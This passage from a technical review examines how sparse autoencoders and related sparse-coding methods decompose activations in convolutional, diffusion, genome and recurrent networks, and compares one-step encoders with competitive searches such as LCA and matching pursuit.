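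The training data came from ten grid squares in each ImageNet training image. Most squares, such as those showing background, have small activations, so Gorton sampled squares in proportion to the size of their activation. Each SAE was trained on five billion shuffled vectors. This sampling saves computation but leaves less training data for features that always activate weakly.

To check what a feature responds to, Gorton divided its range of activity into ten equal intervals and looked at random images from each, since the strongest examples alone can make a feature look more consistent than it is. Gorton also used feature visualisation as a second check. One feature in the second layer responds to brightness gradients. Researchers had been unable to classify the unit that contributes most to it, and the SAE split that unit's activity among features for brightness gradients at several orientations,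 colour contrasts and more complicated striped patterns. In mixed3b, the SAE split a unit that responds most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation.

Gorton tested the curve detectors more systematically, measuring how the SAE's features responded to artificial curves of many orientations and radii, as earlier researchers had done for single units. Some features closely matched the known units, and others responded to orientations between those the known units detect. An SAE tends to split a continuous feature, such as curve orientation, into several that each cover part of the range, so the number of new detectors probably depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

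Gorton also examined one of the double curve detectors. The three features that contributed most to it were two single curve detectors and another double one. Gorton suspected that the remaining double feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the double feature's maximum activity fell and the two single features' maximum activity increased. This supports the suspicion, but a preference for fewer active atoms could produce the same result. A more direct test would be to check whether later layers treat the two curves differently.

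Gorton offers these results as examples and does not measure how common they are. The experiment did not test whether changing a feature affected the classifier's output, and it had no control with random weights. Such a control would be useful because curves are common in photographs. The second layer of Zeiler and colleagues' convolutional dictionary contained curves even though no classifier was involved. The close match between some features and known units is better evidence that the SAE found something specific to InceptionV1. Fel and colleagues also relied on responses to artificial curves as evidence for their single block for all curve orientations.

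### Branches in the later layers

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, to find out whether each branch specialises in certain kinds of feature. Bozoukov trained SAEs on whole layers because features often combine channels from several branches. The SAEs used TopK with 32 active atoms and had 16 times as many atoms as channels. They used the same weights for encoding and decoding to reduce the number of atoms that never activate. Training used about a billion vectors per layer, taken from the ten squares with the largest activations in each image.

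The features that depend most on the 5 by 5 branch seem to change with depth. In mixed4a they respond to complex geometric shapes, in mixed4b to animals in a particular pose or part of the picture, and in mixed4d and mixed4e to particular species. Colour features in mixed4d depend heavily on the 1 by 1 branch, whose windows cover a single square.

For features of animal parts in mixed4d, the 5 by 5 branch supplies about 40 to 60 per cent of the atom's size. That branch has 64 of the layer's 528 channels, so it would hold about 12 per cent of a random direction's squared length, or 35 per cent of its length. The specialisation is therefore strong if "size" means squared length, but fairly modest if it means length.

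Bozoukov also traced connections between layers. This involved deleting the activation vector most closely related to a feature, finding the vector in the next layer that changed most, and then looking for the SAE feature most similar to that vector. In one example, the trace went from features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, and then to features for white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d.

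This intervenes on the network, but it deletes everything at a grid square, so the effect might come from any of the other features active there. The labels come from feature visualisations and from images that activate each feature.

### Removing features from image classifiers

Other studies of convolutional classifiers have edited SAE features directly. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network, to distinguish 70 families of aircraft with 92 per cent accuracy. The network's last stage has a 7 by 7 grid with 768 channels. Sharma treated each grid position as a separate vector and trained an SAE with 8,192 atoms on these vectors. The SAE explained 99.8 per cent of the variance on test images.

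The top examples for many features showed recognisable parts, such as cockpits, landing gear or the struts between a biplane's wings. Some features combined a part with a type of aircraft. One feature's top examples showed rear landing gear and sometimes engines, but only on Boeing 737s. Sharma chose eight features and, for the 50 image patches that activated each most strongly, set the feature to zero either at one square or at all 49. As controls, Sharma removed a random feature or passed the activations through the SAE without removing any.

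The network averages the 49 squares before classifying, so removing a feature from one square changes the average by only a forty-ninth of the feature's contribution there. Removing it from all 49 squares avoids this dilution, but the remaining features may still be enough to identify the aircraft. Sharma concludes that the SAE can find features relevant to the class, but that the evidence for a class is often spread over several squares and features.

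Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, obtained large effects in ResNet-18, another convolutional classifier, using a dataset with ten classes. The SAE took in the single vector that remains after the network averages its grid, so it could not reveal anything about spatial structure. Flovik then used an atom to change the weights of the final classification layer:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\, 1 - \alpha|c_j|)$$

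Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from channel $j$ to class $i$, $c_j$ is the atom's entry for that channel, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppressing the feature most associated with churches reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on other classes. Suppressing a feature for towers reduced accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are tall and narrow, but hardly affected accuracy on churches, which have other recognisable parts.

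The tower result is more informative than the class removal. In a layer just before the classifier, a feature dominated by one class may represent little more than the class itself, so removing the feature should disable that class. The edit also weakens every channel the atom uses, even in images where the feature is inactive. Two other methods removed a class about as well, and one of them, adapted from language models, did not use an SAE.

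Most other work on convolutional classifiers has tested what information the SAE's code contains. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found very consistent results for ResNet across SAE types and sizes. It also found that, for the sparsest SAEs, a linear classifier was more accurate when trained on the SAE's values before the activation function rather than after it, which suggests that enforcing sparsity had discarded information about the class.

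### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate an image by starting with noise and removing some of it at each step. Many use a U-Net, which shrinks the image's grid in stages and then enlarges it. The U-Net in the image generator SDXL combines convolutional layers with transformer blocks, through which the text prompt influences the image.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four steps. Each SAE had 5,120 atoms and trained on 384 million vectors. These vectors were the updates that four transformer blocks make at each position in a 16 by 16 grid. The features therefore come from the attention-based part of a network that also uses convolutions, and they provide little evidence about the convolutions.

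Surkov and colleagues edited the images by adding or subtracting an atom in chosen squares. Their main test used 296 pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". They generated both images from the same noise, located the relevant object in each, and moved features from one run into the other. In eight of nine kinds of edit, moving SAE features produced images that matched the new prompt better than moving single neurons or whole activations did, for the same amount of change to the image. Moving whole activations was still highly effective, and the SAE edits approached its results as more features were moved, so the main advantage of the SAE was finer control.

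The exception was deleting an object, which often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. Editing the squares where an object was may not remove it if several later blocks still receive the prompt and can redraw it.

SAEs trained on one-step generation also reconstructed activations well when the model took four steps, and when the original SDXL took many more. Pooling across time steps is part of premise 2. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) also pools across blocks, using one dictionary of 10,240 atoms for the same four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL. Activations differ between blocks and drift over time, so the encoder has a small correction for each block and another that depends on the step. This SAE explained 60 per cent of the variance, compared with 51 per cent for four separate SAEs in a one-step setting. The two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that blocks and steps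 can share atoms if the encoder adapts to each.

Lei and Yao then selected ten features per block for a concept and subtracted them during generation. On 142 prompts from a benchmark of unsafe content, a nudity detector flagged 59 images before the edit and one after. For nudity, they subtracted about five times the top feature's own contribution, up to a limit on the total change, which pushes the activation well past the point where the feature is absent. The result shows that the direction can control the image, but it is weaker evidence that the unedited network uses the feature.

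Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) show in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that strong edits can damage images. They tested four SAE-based methods for removing objects from images made by SDXL Turbo and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. A vision-language model detected visible artefacts in 43 to 61 per cent of the edited images, compared with 1 to 2 per cent of unedited ones. In a smaller sample, human raters found even more artefacts after editing. At typical edit strengths, between 19 and 84 per cent of the edited activation values fell outside the network's normal range.

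The same SAEs located objects well, so Cassano and colleagues used the features only to find the squares containing an object, then replaced the activations in those squares with others from the same image. This reduced artefacts to between 8 and 23 per cent.

With one of the SAEs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing only the squares where the object's features were active made the object unrecognisable to a classifier in 49 per cent of images. Replacing the adjacent squares as well raised this to 85 per cent. Editing only the squares where a feature is active can therefore understate the feature's importance. On SDXL Turbo, both steering and replacement succeeded in only about 14 per cent of cases.

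Fel and colleagues steered SDXL with their blocks of atoms. They fixed a block's contribution at chosen values while the model generated images of a pretzel, a hat or a cup of coffee. The images changed gradually as they moved these values along the block's curved set of activations. This is also an intervention on the network, though the evidence consists of example images.

### Genome models

Evo 2 is a DNA model that processes its input mainly with convolutions along the sequence. Goodfire and the Arc Institute released an SAE for layer 26 of the seven-billion-parameter version. The SAE maps the 4,096 activations at each position to 32,768 features. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that found features for general properties of genomes, including prophages (stretches of viral DNA inside a bacterial genome).

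The screening study looked for features linked to biosecurity by averaging each feature's activity over stretches of DNA and comparing stretches with and without the relevant annotation. Because it used the same data to select and display the features, it describes the matches as candidates that still need independent validation. It did not edit any feature in Evo 2.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) applied a similar approach to HyenaDNA, a much smaller model built from long convolutions. It trained an SAE on activation vectors from the third layer, shuffled so that vectors from the same sequence seldom appeared together. It then compared the SAE's features with known binding sites, short stretches of DNA where regulatory proteins attach, and scored the match at each nucleotide, a single letter of DNA.

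Scoring each letter separately can give a good feature a low score. Suppose a feature is active at one letter of every ten-letter binding site and nowhere else. It identifies every site with no false positives, but it covers only a tenth of the labelled letters, so its F1 score is 0.18. A convolutional model could easily produce such a feature, since one position can summarise the letters around it. Scoring whole sites would avoid the problem.

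### Vision transformers as a comparison

Researchers have run more intervention studies on vision transformers, though many of the results are individual examples. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained SAEs on layer 11 of CLIP and DINOv2. They changed selected features and added the SAE's reconstruction error back, so that the edit was the only difference from the original activation. When they reduced a feature for blue feathers in a photograph of a blue jay, a classifier using CLIP's activations predicted Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue, instead of blue jay. When they suppressed a sand feature at every patch, a classifier that labels each region of an image replaced "sand" with "earth" and "water" and hardly changed its other labels.

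These edits had the effects expected from the labels, which is more than any of the InceptionV1 studies established. But layer 11 is close to the output of these models, and the decisions came from simple classifiers that Stevens and colleagues trained on top. The output of an early curve detector passes through many more layers before it can affect a prediction, so removing the detector may have a less predictable effect.

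Some intervention studies test only a classifier added to the network. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a linear classifier to recognise actions from an SAE's code, then set the classifier's 50 most important features to zero. Accuracy fell from 19.1 to 16.3 per cent, while removing 50 random features had almost no effect. The video model ran unchanged, so the result is evidence only about which features the classifier uses.

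*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes a check on edits inside an image encoder. The check removes a feature from one SAE, removes the matching feature from a second SAE trained with a different random seed, and compares the changes in the encoder's output. If the changes differ, the effect of the edit depends on the SAE's random seed. The check also handles cases where the second SAE has split the feature into several.

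A feature's label can be wrong even when its top examples look consistent. In a vision transformer, attention can bring information to a patch from anywhere in the image, so the patch where a feature is active may not contain what activated it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced features in a large CLIP model back to the image patches that activated them. One feature, which they labelled "despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. Spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the image had activated it.

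To confirm such causes, Han and colleagues added patches of the original image to a blank image, one at a time. The patches that their tracing method ranked highest restored a feature's activity much faster than the patches where the feature had been most active. They also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Features with distant causes were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, where they made up about 14 per cent. These experiments changed the image, so they show what activates a feature but not how the model uses it.

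Convolutional networks limit this problem in their early layers, where each grid square depends only on a small window of pixels around it. The window grows with depth, and by the later layers of InceptionV1 it covers much of the image. Bozoukov's features for animals on the left or right of a picture come from layers where pixels far from a grid square could activate a feature there. Inserting patches into a blank image would be a simple way to check these features' labels.

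## Computing the code: one feedforward step or repeated competition

Olshausen and Field searched for the best code for each image patch. An SAE instead computes one weighted sum per atom and applies a threshold, which is much faster but means the atoms can't affect one another. Premise 3 is that this single step is enough.

The search is recurrent because it keeps updating a code until the code settles, but the network under study doesn't have to be. Researchers can run a recurrent search on the activations of a feedforward network, or a one-step SAE on the hidden states of a recurrent one.

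### The locally competitive algorithm

Rozell, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Sparse Coding via Thresholding and Local Competition in Neural Circuits*, designed a search that a circuit of neurons could carry out. In their locally competitive algorithm (LCA), each atom has an internal state $u_i$ as well as a coefficient $z_i$. With nonnegative coefficients, the equations are

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = D^\top x - u - (D^\top D - I)\,z, \qquad z = \max(u - \lambda,\, 0)$$

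The term $D^\top x$ drives each atom in proportion to how well it matches the input. The term $-u$ is a leak that pulls each state back towards zero, and $\tau$ sets the speed. The last term makes each active atom inhibit the atoms that resemble it, more strongly the more they overlap. Subtracting the identity matrix $I$ from the overlaps $D^\top D$ removes each atom's overlap with itself, so it doesn't inhibit itself. Atoms whose states stay below the threshold $\lambda$ have a coefficient of zero and inhibit nothing. The code settles at the minimum of $\tfrac12\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, which is the SAE's loss with the error term halved.

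Suppose two atoms have an overlap of 0.8, the input is the first atom, and the threshold is 0.5. The input's inner products with the two atoms are 1 and 0.8. An encoder that uses the dictionary's own transpose subtracts the threshold from each and returns (0.5, 0.3), which wrongly includes the second atom.

In the LCA, both states start at zero and rise. The first atom crosses the threshold sooner and begins to inhibit the second. The second becomes weakly active for a moment, but once $z_1$ reaches 0.5, the inhibition is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The second state settles at 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the final code is (0.5, 0). This is an example of explaining away, where one cause accounts for the evidence and so leaves less reason to believe in another that would have produced similar evidence.

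The one-step code is the wrong one here, yet it has the lower squared reconstruction error, 0.10 compared with 0.25 for the LCA's code. The threshold shrinks the correct coefficient from 1 to 0.5 in both codes, and the spurious second atom in the one-step code makes up some of the loss. The LCA's code is better only on the full objective, where it scores 0.375 and the one-step code scores 0.45 (lower is better).

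Such pairs are common in spatial data because a smooth atom nearly matches slightly shifted copies of itself. When an input exactly matches one copy of Simon and Elad's flat atom, which is eight positions long, the three nearest copies on each side overlap that copy by 7/8, 6/8 and 5/8. A single step with the same threshold therefore activates seven atoms for one feature, which appears at seven adjacent positions in the activation map. With competition, the state of each wrong copy settles at half its overlap, which is below the threshold, so the feature appears only at the correct position.

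A one-square SAE avoids the problem of shifted copies, but its atoms can still overlap within a square, for example when they cover the possible orientations of a curve.

### Contextual effects in the visual cortex

Olshausen and Field had suggested that this kind of selection might explain why the responses of simple cells in V1 are not plain weighted sums of their inputs. Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, tested the idea by repeating physiologists' experiments on a simulated LCA. They trained a dictionary on natural scenes, with about four times as many atoms as dimensions, and recorded from 72 units, using the same settings for all the main experiments.

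Some units showed end-stopping, meaning they responded less to a bar once it extended beyond their receptive fields. As the bar grew, the drive from the input levelled off, but the inhibition kept increasing. Most of this inhibition came from units with overlapping fields along the same line, which represented the longer bar better.

Like real cells, the model's units also responded to nearly the same range of orientations at every contrast, probably because raising the contrast made competing units more active too. A weighted sum followed by a threshold cannot do this, because higher contrast lifts more orientations above the threshold. An SAE encoder has this form, and Michaud and colleagues found that such encoders gain little from tiling a circle when the feature varies in strength. A competitive search could in principle keep the tiles narrow at every strength.

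The model's effects were similar in kind to those in real cells, but weaker. When physiologists lay a second grating at right angles over a cell's preferred one, the cell responds less. At low contrast, cat cells kept 11 per cent of their response on average, against 59 per cent for the model's units. At high contrast, the figures were 71 and 95 per cent. The model's units also preferred stimuli 1.16 times as large at low contrast as at high contrast, compared with about 2.3 times in one study of macaques.

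The fit also depended on stopping the search early. Zhu and Rozell ran the LCA for 25 small time steps per frame of a moving stimulus. When they let it settle fully, far too many units were completely silenced by stimuli in their surroundings. A predictive coding model with a different objective produces most of the same effects, so sparse coding is not the only explanation.

Capparelli, Pawelzik and Ernst (2019) object that most measured effects come from stimuli well outside a cell's receptive field, whereas atoms in the LCA inhibit one another only if they overlap. *Constrained inference in sparse coding reproduces contextual effects* adds long-range connections between neighbouring patches, so that an edge in one patch can help explain an aligned edge in the next. After training on natural images, these connections mostly linked units with similar preferred orientations, as long-range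 connections in V1 do. A one-square SAE shares the basic LCA's limitation, and a better search at each square would not remove it.

### What a single step can and cannot learn

The SAE encoder is closely related to a standard search method called iterative soft thresholding (ISTA), which repeats the update

$$z^{(t+1)} = \max\!\Big(z^{(t)} + \tfrac{1}{c}\,D^\top\big(x - Dz^{(t)}\big) - \tfrac{\lambda}{c},\; 0\Big)$$

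The number $c$ controls the step size. Each update corrects the code using the difference between the input and the current reconstruction. If the code starts at zero and $c = 1$, the first update is $\max(D^\top x - \lambda, 0)$, which is an SAE encoder whose weights are the transpose of the dictionary. The second update would be the first to account for what the other atoms already contribute to the reconstruction.

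Most SAEs have untied encoder weights, so training can choose $W_e$ separately from $D$. This is enough to fix the two-atom example. Setting the first encoder row to $(d_1 - 0.8\,d_2)/0.36$ gives an inner product of 1 with the first atom and 0 with the second, and the second row can do the reverse. The encoder then recovers the correct coefficients for any mixture of the two atoms without iteration. However, the new rows are longer than the atoms, so noise passes through about 1.7 times as strongly.

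The repair works because there are as many dimensions as atoms. With three atoms in two dimensions, as in the example of atoms 120 degrees apart, each pair of active features needs different encoder weights. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove this more generally in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. If the number of atoms $N$ exceeds the number of dimensions $M$ and two or more atoms can be active, no encoder that computes one weighted sum per atom and applies a nonlinearity to each sum can recover every sparse code, even when a search could. The $N$ sums depend on the same $M$ numbers, so they can vary in only $M$ independent ways, and applying a nonlinearity to each sum separately cannot remove this limit.

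The distance between the encoder's code and the best sparse code is called the *amortisation gap*, because the encoder relies on a search done once, during training, instead of searching again for every input. O'Neill and colleagues' theorem shows that the gap cannot be zero for all sparse codes, but not how large it is for the codes that a real network produces. A network might rarely activate the difficult combinations.

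Encoders can also have more than one step. LISTA, Gregor and LeCun's learned version of ISTA, stacks a fixed number of updates as network layers and trains their weights. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) gives each layer the form $S_\lambda(W_1 x + W_2 z)$, where $S_\lambda$ shrinks values towards zero and $W_2$ lets the current code affect the next one. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that LISTA's usual training needs many inputs paired with their correct codes, while an SAE needs only activations. Training on the sparse coding loss removes the need for these pairs. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) trains its encoder this way, then uses the encoder's output as the starting point for a further search.

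### How much better encoders help

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between true and recovered coefficients. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding with an iterative search scored over 10 per cent higher than the SAE. Replacing the SAE's encoder with an MLP improved the codes only slightly, but sparse coding and the MLP both learned dictionaries about 10 per cent closer to the true one than the SAE did. The gap was wider in a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

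The results on a real language model were less clear-cut. O'Neill and colleagues trained three kinds of encoder on layer 9 activations of GPT-2 Small from 406 million tokens, each with 16,896 atoms for 768 dimensions. An automated test like Cunningham and colleagues' then scored how accurately written descriptions predicted the activity of 500 features per method. The median F1 score was about 0.6 for both the SAE and an LCA with 100 steps per batch, and 0.83 for an encoder with one hidden layer (an MLP). The LCA's search therefore did not make features more readable, but the more powerful feedforward encoder made them much more so. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the LCA's result to poor tuning and say that the MLP's advantage still needs explaining. The descriptions were based on each feature's ten strongest examples, so they may not describe weak activity well.

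A search can also shape the dictionary during training. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built an SAE around matching pursuit (MP-SAE), which selects one atom at a time. Starting with the residual $r = x - b_d$, each step finds the atom with the largest inner product with $r$, adds that inner product to the atom's coefficient, and subtracts the atom's contribution:

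$$j = \arg\max_i\, d_i^\top r, \qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j + d_j^\top r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - (d_j^\top r)\,d_j$$

In the two-atom example, the first step finds the code (1, 0) and leaves no residual. For the mixture $2d_1 + d_2$ of atoms 120 degrees apart, four steps give about (1.88, 0.94, 0), and further steps approach the true code (2, 1, 0). One feedforward step missed the second feature in this mixture.

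Costa and colleagues compared the MP-SAE with four one-step SAEs on images of handwritten digits. With ten active atoms per image, the one-step SAEs stopped improving as their dictionaries grew, while the MP-SAE kept improving. It used half as many parameters because it needs no separate encoder weights. Its dictionary had more overlap between atoms than most of the others, yet the atoms it selected for any one image overlapped less. Costa and colleagues argue that a one-step encoder works well only if atoms are nearly perpendicular, so training pushes the whole dictionary in that direction even if the true features overlap. The choice of encoder can therefore change both which features an SAE finds and when those features activate.

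A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), tested this on 20 artificial features arranged in a tree, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Two standard SAEs learned child atoms that had absorbed part of the parent's direction. A third, designed for hierarchies, kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. The MP-SAE recovered both the separate levels and the sibling relations when siblings overlapped little or moderately, but failed when they overlapped strongly. With the same number of active atoms, it also explained more variance than the other SAEs on four vision models. According to the paper, matching pursuit suits features that can be extracted one after another, but its greedy choices may be wrong for other structures.

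Better codes sometimes make a dictionary more useful, but not always. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaced a trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit and kept the dictionary fixed. For very compact dictionaries, this raised the share of a language model's performance that survives reconstruction by 0.073 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 for Llama-3.2-1B, but it cut speed from about 1.8 million tokens a second to 13,000. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews work in which extra ISTA steps on a fixed dictionary improved reconstruction but barely changed the scores of classifiers trained on the codes. In controlled experiments, a faster version of ISTA did not close the gap in recovering true features, which suggests the dictionary was the problem. The review also cites an evaluator who advises against iterative SAEs as a first choice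 for practical work.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes the gap as largest when features are correlated or hierarchical. Convolutional activations probably have such features, since curves at neighbouring orientations have similar channel patterns. There is little direct evidence. O'Neill and colleagues cite one study of convolutional networks in which K-means, which allows only one active atom per input, scored higher than SAEs on readability. K-means is the most extreme form of competition, but it cannot describe two features in one place.

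### Features the network never computed

The best argument for a weak encoder is still Bricken and colleagues' concern that a search may find features the network cannot recover. In the three-atom example, a search can recover feature 1 correctly from every mixture, but no single unit in a following ReLU layer can. The search would then find a feature that is mathematically present but available to the next layer only in distorted form.

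O'Neill and colleagues reply that one step is too strict a limit, because a transformer's activations result from many rounds of attention and MLP layers. This is a good reason to doubt that features are simple functions of the input, but it does not quite answer the objection, which concerns how later layers use the activation. Later layers might never separate two features, or they might separate them over several steps, in which case a one-step encoder would miss something the network uses.

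The kind of stronger encoder also matters. LCA and matching pursuit only find coefficients that rebuild the activation from the dictionary. An MLP encoder has thousands of hidden units and can learn to activate an atom under complicated conditions. The atom must still help with reconstruction, but the encoder, rather than the model under study, may have computed the pattern that activates it. This might explain some of the MLP's high readability score on GPT-2. Readability scores cannot distinguish the encoder's patterns from the model's, and O'Neill and colleagues did not test whether editing the features changes the model's behaviour as predicted.

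### A convolutional network's forward pass as a pursuit

Convolutional networks make the question sharper, because their layers have the same form as a one-step encoder. Papyan and colleagues build a theory on this resemblance in their analysis of convolutional networks. They suppose that an image $x$ has a sparse code $z_1$ in a convolutional dictionary $D_1$, that $z_1$ has a sparse code $z_2$ in a second convolutional dictionary, and so on:

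$$x = D_1 z_1, \qquad z_1 = D_2 z_2, \qquad \dots, \qquad z_{K-1} = D_K z_K$$

The simplest way to recover these codes is to take inner products with the atoms, subtract a threshold $\beta$, set negative values to zero, and repeat the process on the result:

$$\hat z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(D_1^\top x - \beta_1), \qquad \hat z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(D_2^\top \hat z_1 - \beta_2)$$

These are the equations of a convolutional network without pooling, if its filters are the atoms and its biases are the negative thresholds. Papyan and colleagues call the procedure layered thresholding pursuit. If the data fit the model, running the network estimates the codes one layer at a time.

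They also prove when a closely related version of the procedure, whose thresholding keeps negative values as well as positive ones, activates the right atoms. For an input without noise, the first layer succeeds with a suitable threshold if

$$\|z\|_{0,\infty} < \frac12\left(1 + \frac1\mu\,\frac{|z_{\min}|}{|z_{\max}|}\right)$$

where $|z_{\min}|$ and $|z_{\max}|$ are the smallest and largest nonzero coefficients in absolute value. This is the earlier limit for convolutional dictionaries with an extra penalty for uneven coefficients, because the spillover from a strong feature can exceed the whole response to a weak one. With a coherence of 0.09, the limit is six active atoms per stripe if all coefficients are equal and only one if the weakest is a tenth of the strongest. The coefficients come out slightly wrong even when the atoms are right, and each layer passes its errors to the next as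 noise, which tightens the condition further.

Solving basis pursuit at each layer removes the dependence on how uneven the coefficients are. Using ISTA to solve it turns each layer into a small recurrent network, and a single update starting from zero reproduces the ordinary forward pass.

### Whether the channels are already a sparse code

If this theory describes trained networks, the case for SAEs on convolutional layers is weak. Each channel would already be the coefficient map of one atom, so a second dictionary could add little. An SAE trained on $z_1$ should at best relearn $D_2$, the filters of the next layer, so its features would match channels the network already computes. A one-square SAE would do worse, since it could learn only slices of filters that span several squares.

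But the resemblance follows from algebra, because any layer with a ReLU can be written as a thresholding step, whether or not its input is a sparse sum of its filters. *Reframing Neural Networks* (2021) states the required assumptions, which are that training has produced dictionaries for which sparse solutions exist and that coherence is low at every layer.

*Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) measured coherence in AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers. The right-hand column gives the limit that the number of active atoms must stay below when all coefficients are equal, which is the most favourable case.

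| Layer | Coherence of trained filters | Coherence of random filters | Limit for trained filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 1.97 |

The guarantee therefore covers one active atom per stripe in every layer. Random filters would raise that limit to between three and five. AlexNet's activations are much denser than the theory permits, with 10 to 88 per cent of the values nonzero, depending on the stage of the network. Its convolutional layers have at least 96 channels, so even 10 per cent means about ten active channels at an average square, and a stripe covers many squares.

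The forward pass may still find the right code when these conditions are broken. *Towards an understanding of CNNs* (2018) stresses that they are worst-case conditions, and in Papyan, Sulam and Elad's simulations, better pursuit algorithms succeeded in cases far outside those their guarantees cover. A network can also be built to fit the model. *Multi-Layer Convolutional Sparse Modeling* (2017) trained three layers of dictionaries on handwritten digits, with atoms that grew from small edges to whole digits, and obtained sparse codes at every layer. This depended on making the second and third dictionaries very sparse too, which ordinary classifier training does not require.

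High coherence causes errors even outside the worst case. If two filters overlap by 0.92, an input that matches one of them drives the other almost as strongly, and a single ReLU step cannot suppress the second response. The channels then contain the same kind of error as the one-step code (0.5, 0.3). An SAE can learn this joint pattern as one atom and so carry out some of the competition that the layer skipped. However, the pattern's direction changes somewhat with the strength of the feature. When the feature is twice as strong, the same threshold gives (1.5, 1.1), and when it is weak, only the first channel responds.

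Channels in InceptionV1 also seem to be a partial code, since only some of the curve features in Gorton's SAE matched single units. How much an SAE adds to the channels probably varies by network and layer, so researchers need to score a layer's channels by the same tests as the SAE's features. In a Sokoban-playing network that is both convolutional and recurrent, the channels scored better than SAE features.

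## Recurrent networks: features stored in a changing state

Researchers applying dictionary learning to a recurrent network have to decide which values to decompose, because a layer's output at one step may contain only a small part of the information stored in its state.

### The output and the state

In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent layer, the output and the memory are the same vector. At each step the layer computes a candidate vector $u_t$ from the new input and the old state, then mixes it into the state:

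$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The gate $z_t$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. Where it is near 0, the old value stays, and where it is near 1, the new value replaces it. An SAE trained on $h_t$ receives all the information the network has stored at step $t$.

Many newer recurrent language models keep a matrix instead. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer used in the Qwen3.5 models, updates its matrix $S_t$ by the rule

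$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,k_t v_t^\top$$

For each token, the layer computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It stores the value under the key by adding the matrix $k_t v_t^\top$ to its memory. This matrix has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single vector. The number $\alpha_t$ scales down everything already stored, and the term with $k_t k_t^\top$ removes some of what the layer had stored under the same key. To read its memory, the layer computes a query $q_t$ and outputs $S_t^\top q_t$.

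Suppose the state is $k_1 v_1^\top + k_2 v_2^\top$, where the keys are perpendicular unit vectors. A query equal to $k_1$ returns $v_1$. The value $v_2$ is still in the state, and a later query can retrieve it, but it does not affect this output. An SAE trained on outputs therefore cannot find $v_2$ at this step, however good its encoder is. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, each of a layer's parallel memories (heads) stores 16,384 numbers but outputs only 128.

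The case for pooling is also weaker for recurrent networks than for convolutional ones. A recurrent layer applies the same weights at every step, but it also takes its own previous state as input, so the same token can affect the state differently each time it appears.

### Order stored as magnitude

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) found such a difference in GRUs trained on a memory task. Each network read up to nine tokens drawn at random from 30 symbols, then had to repeat them in order. Networks with 48 to 1,024 hidden units all learned the task, and the smallest repeated 95 per cent of sequences perfectly.

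Csordás and colleagues tested whether the network reserves some dimensions of its state for each position in the sequence. They trained a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then ran the network on two sequences, replaced the dimensions for some positions in the first run with their values from the second, and checked whether the network repeated the corresponding mixture of the two sequences. They also tried assigning dimensions to pairs of adjacent tokens.

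Neither edit worked on the two smallest networks. In those networks, the gates closed gradually and all together as the sequence went on, so each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. In the largest network, different gates closed sharply at different positions, which gave each position its own channels. Csordás and colleagues therefore designed a third edit, which replaces the token at position $j$ by changing the state to

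$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

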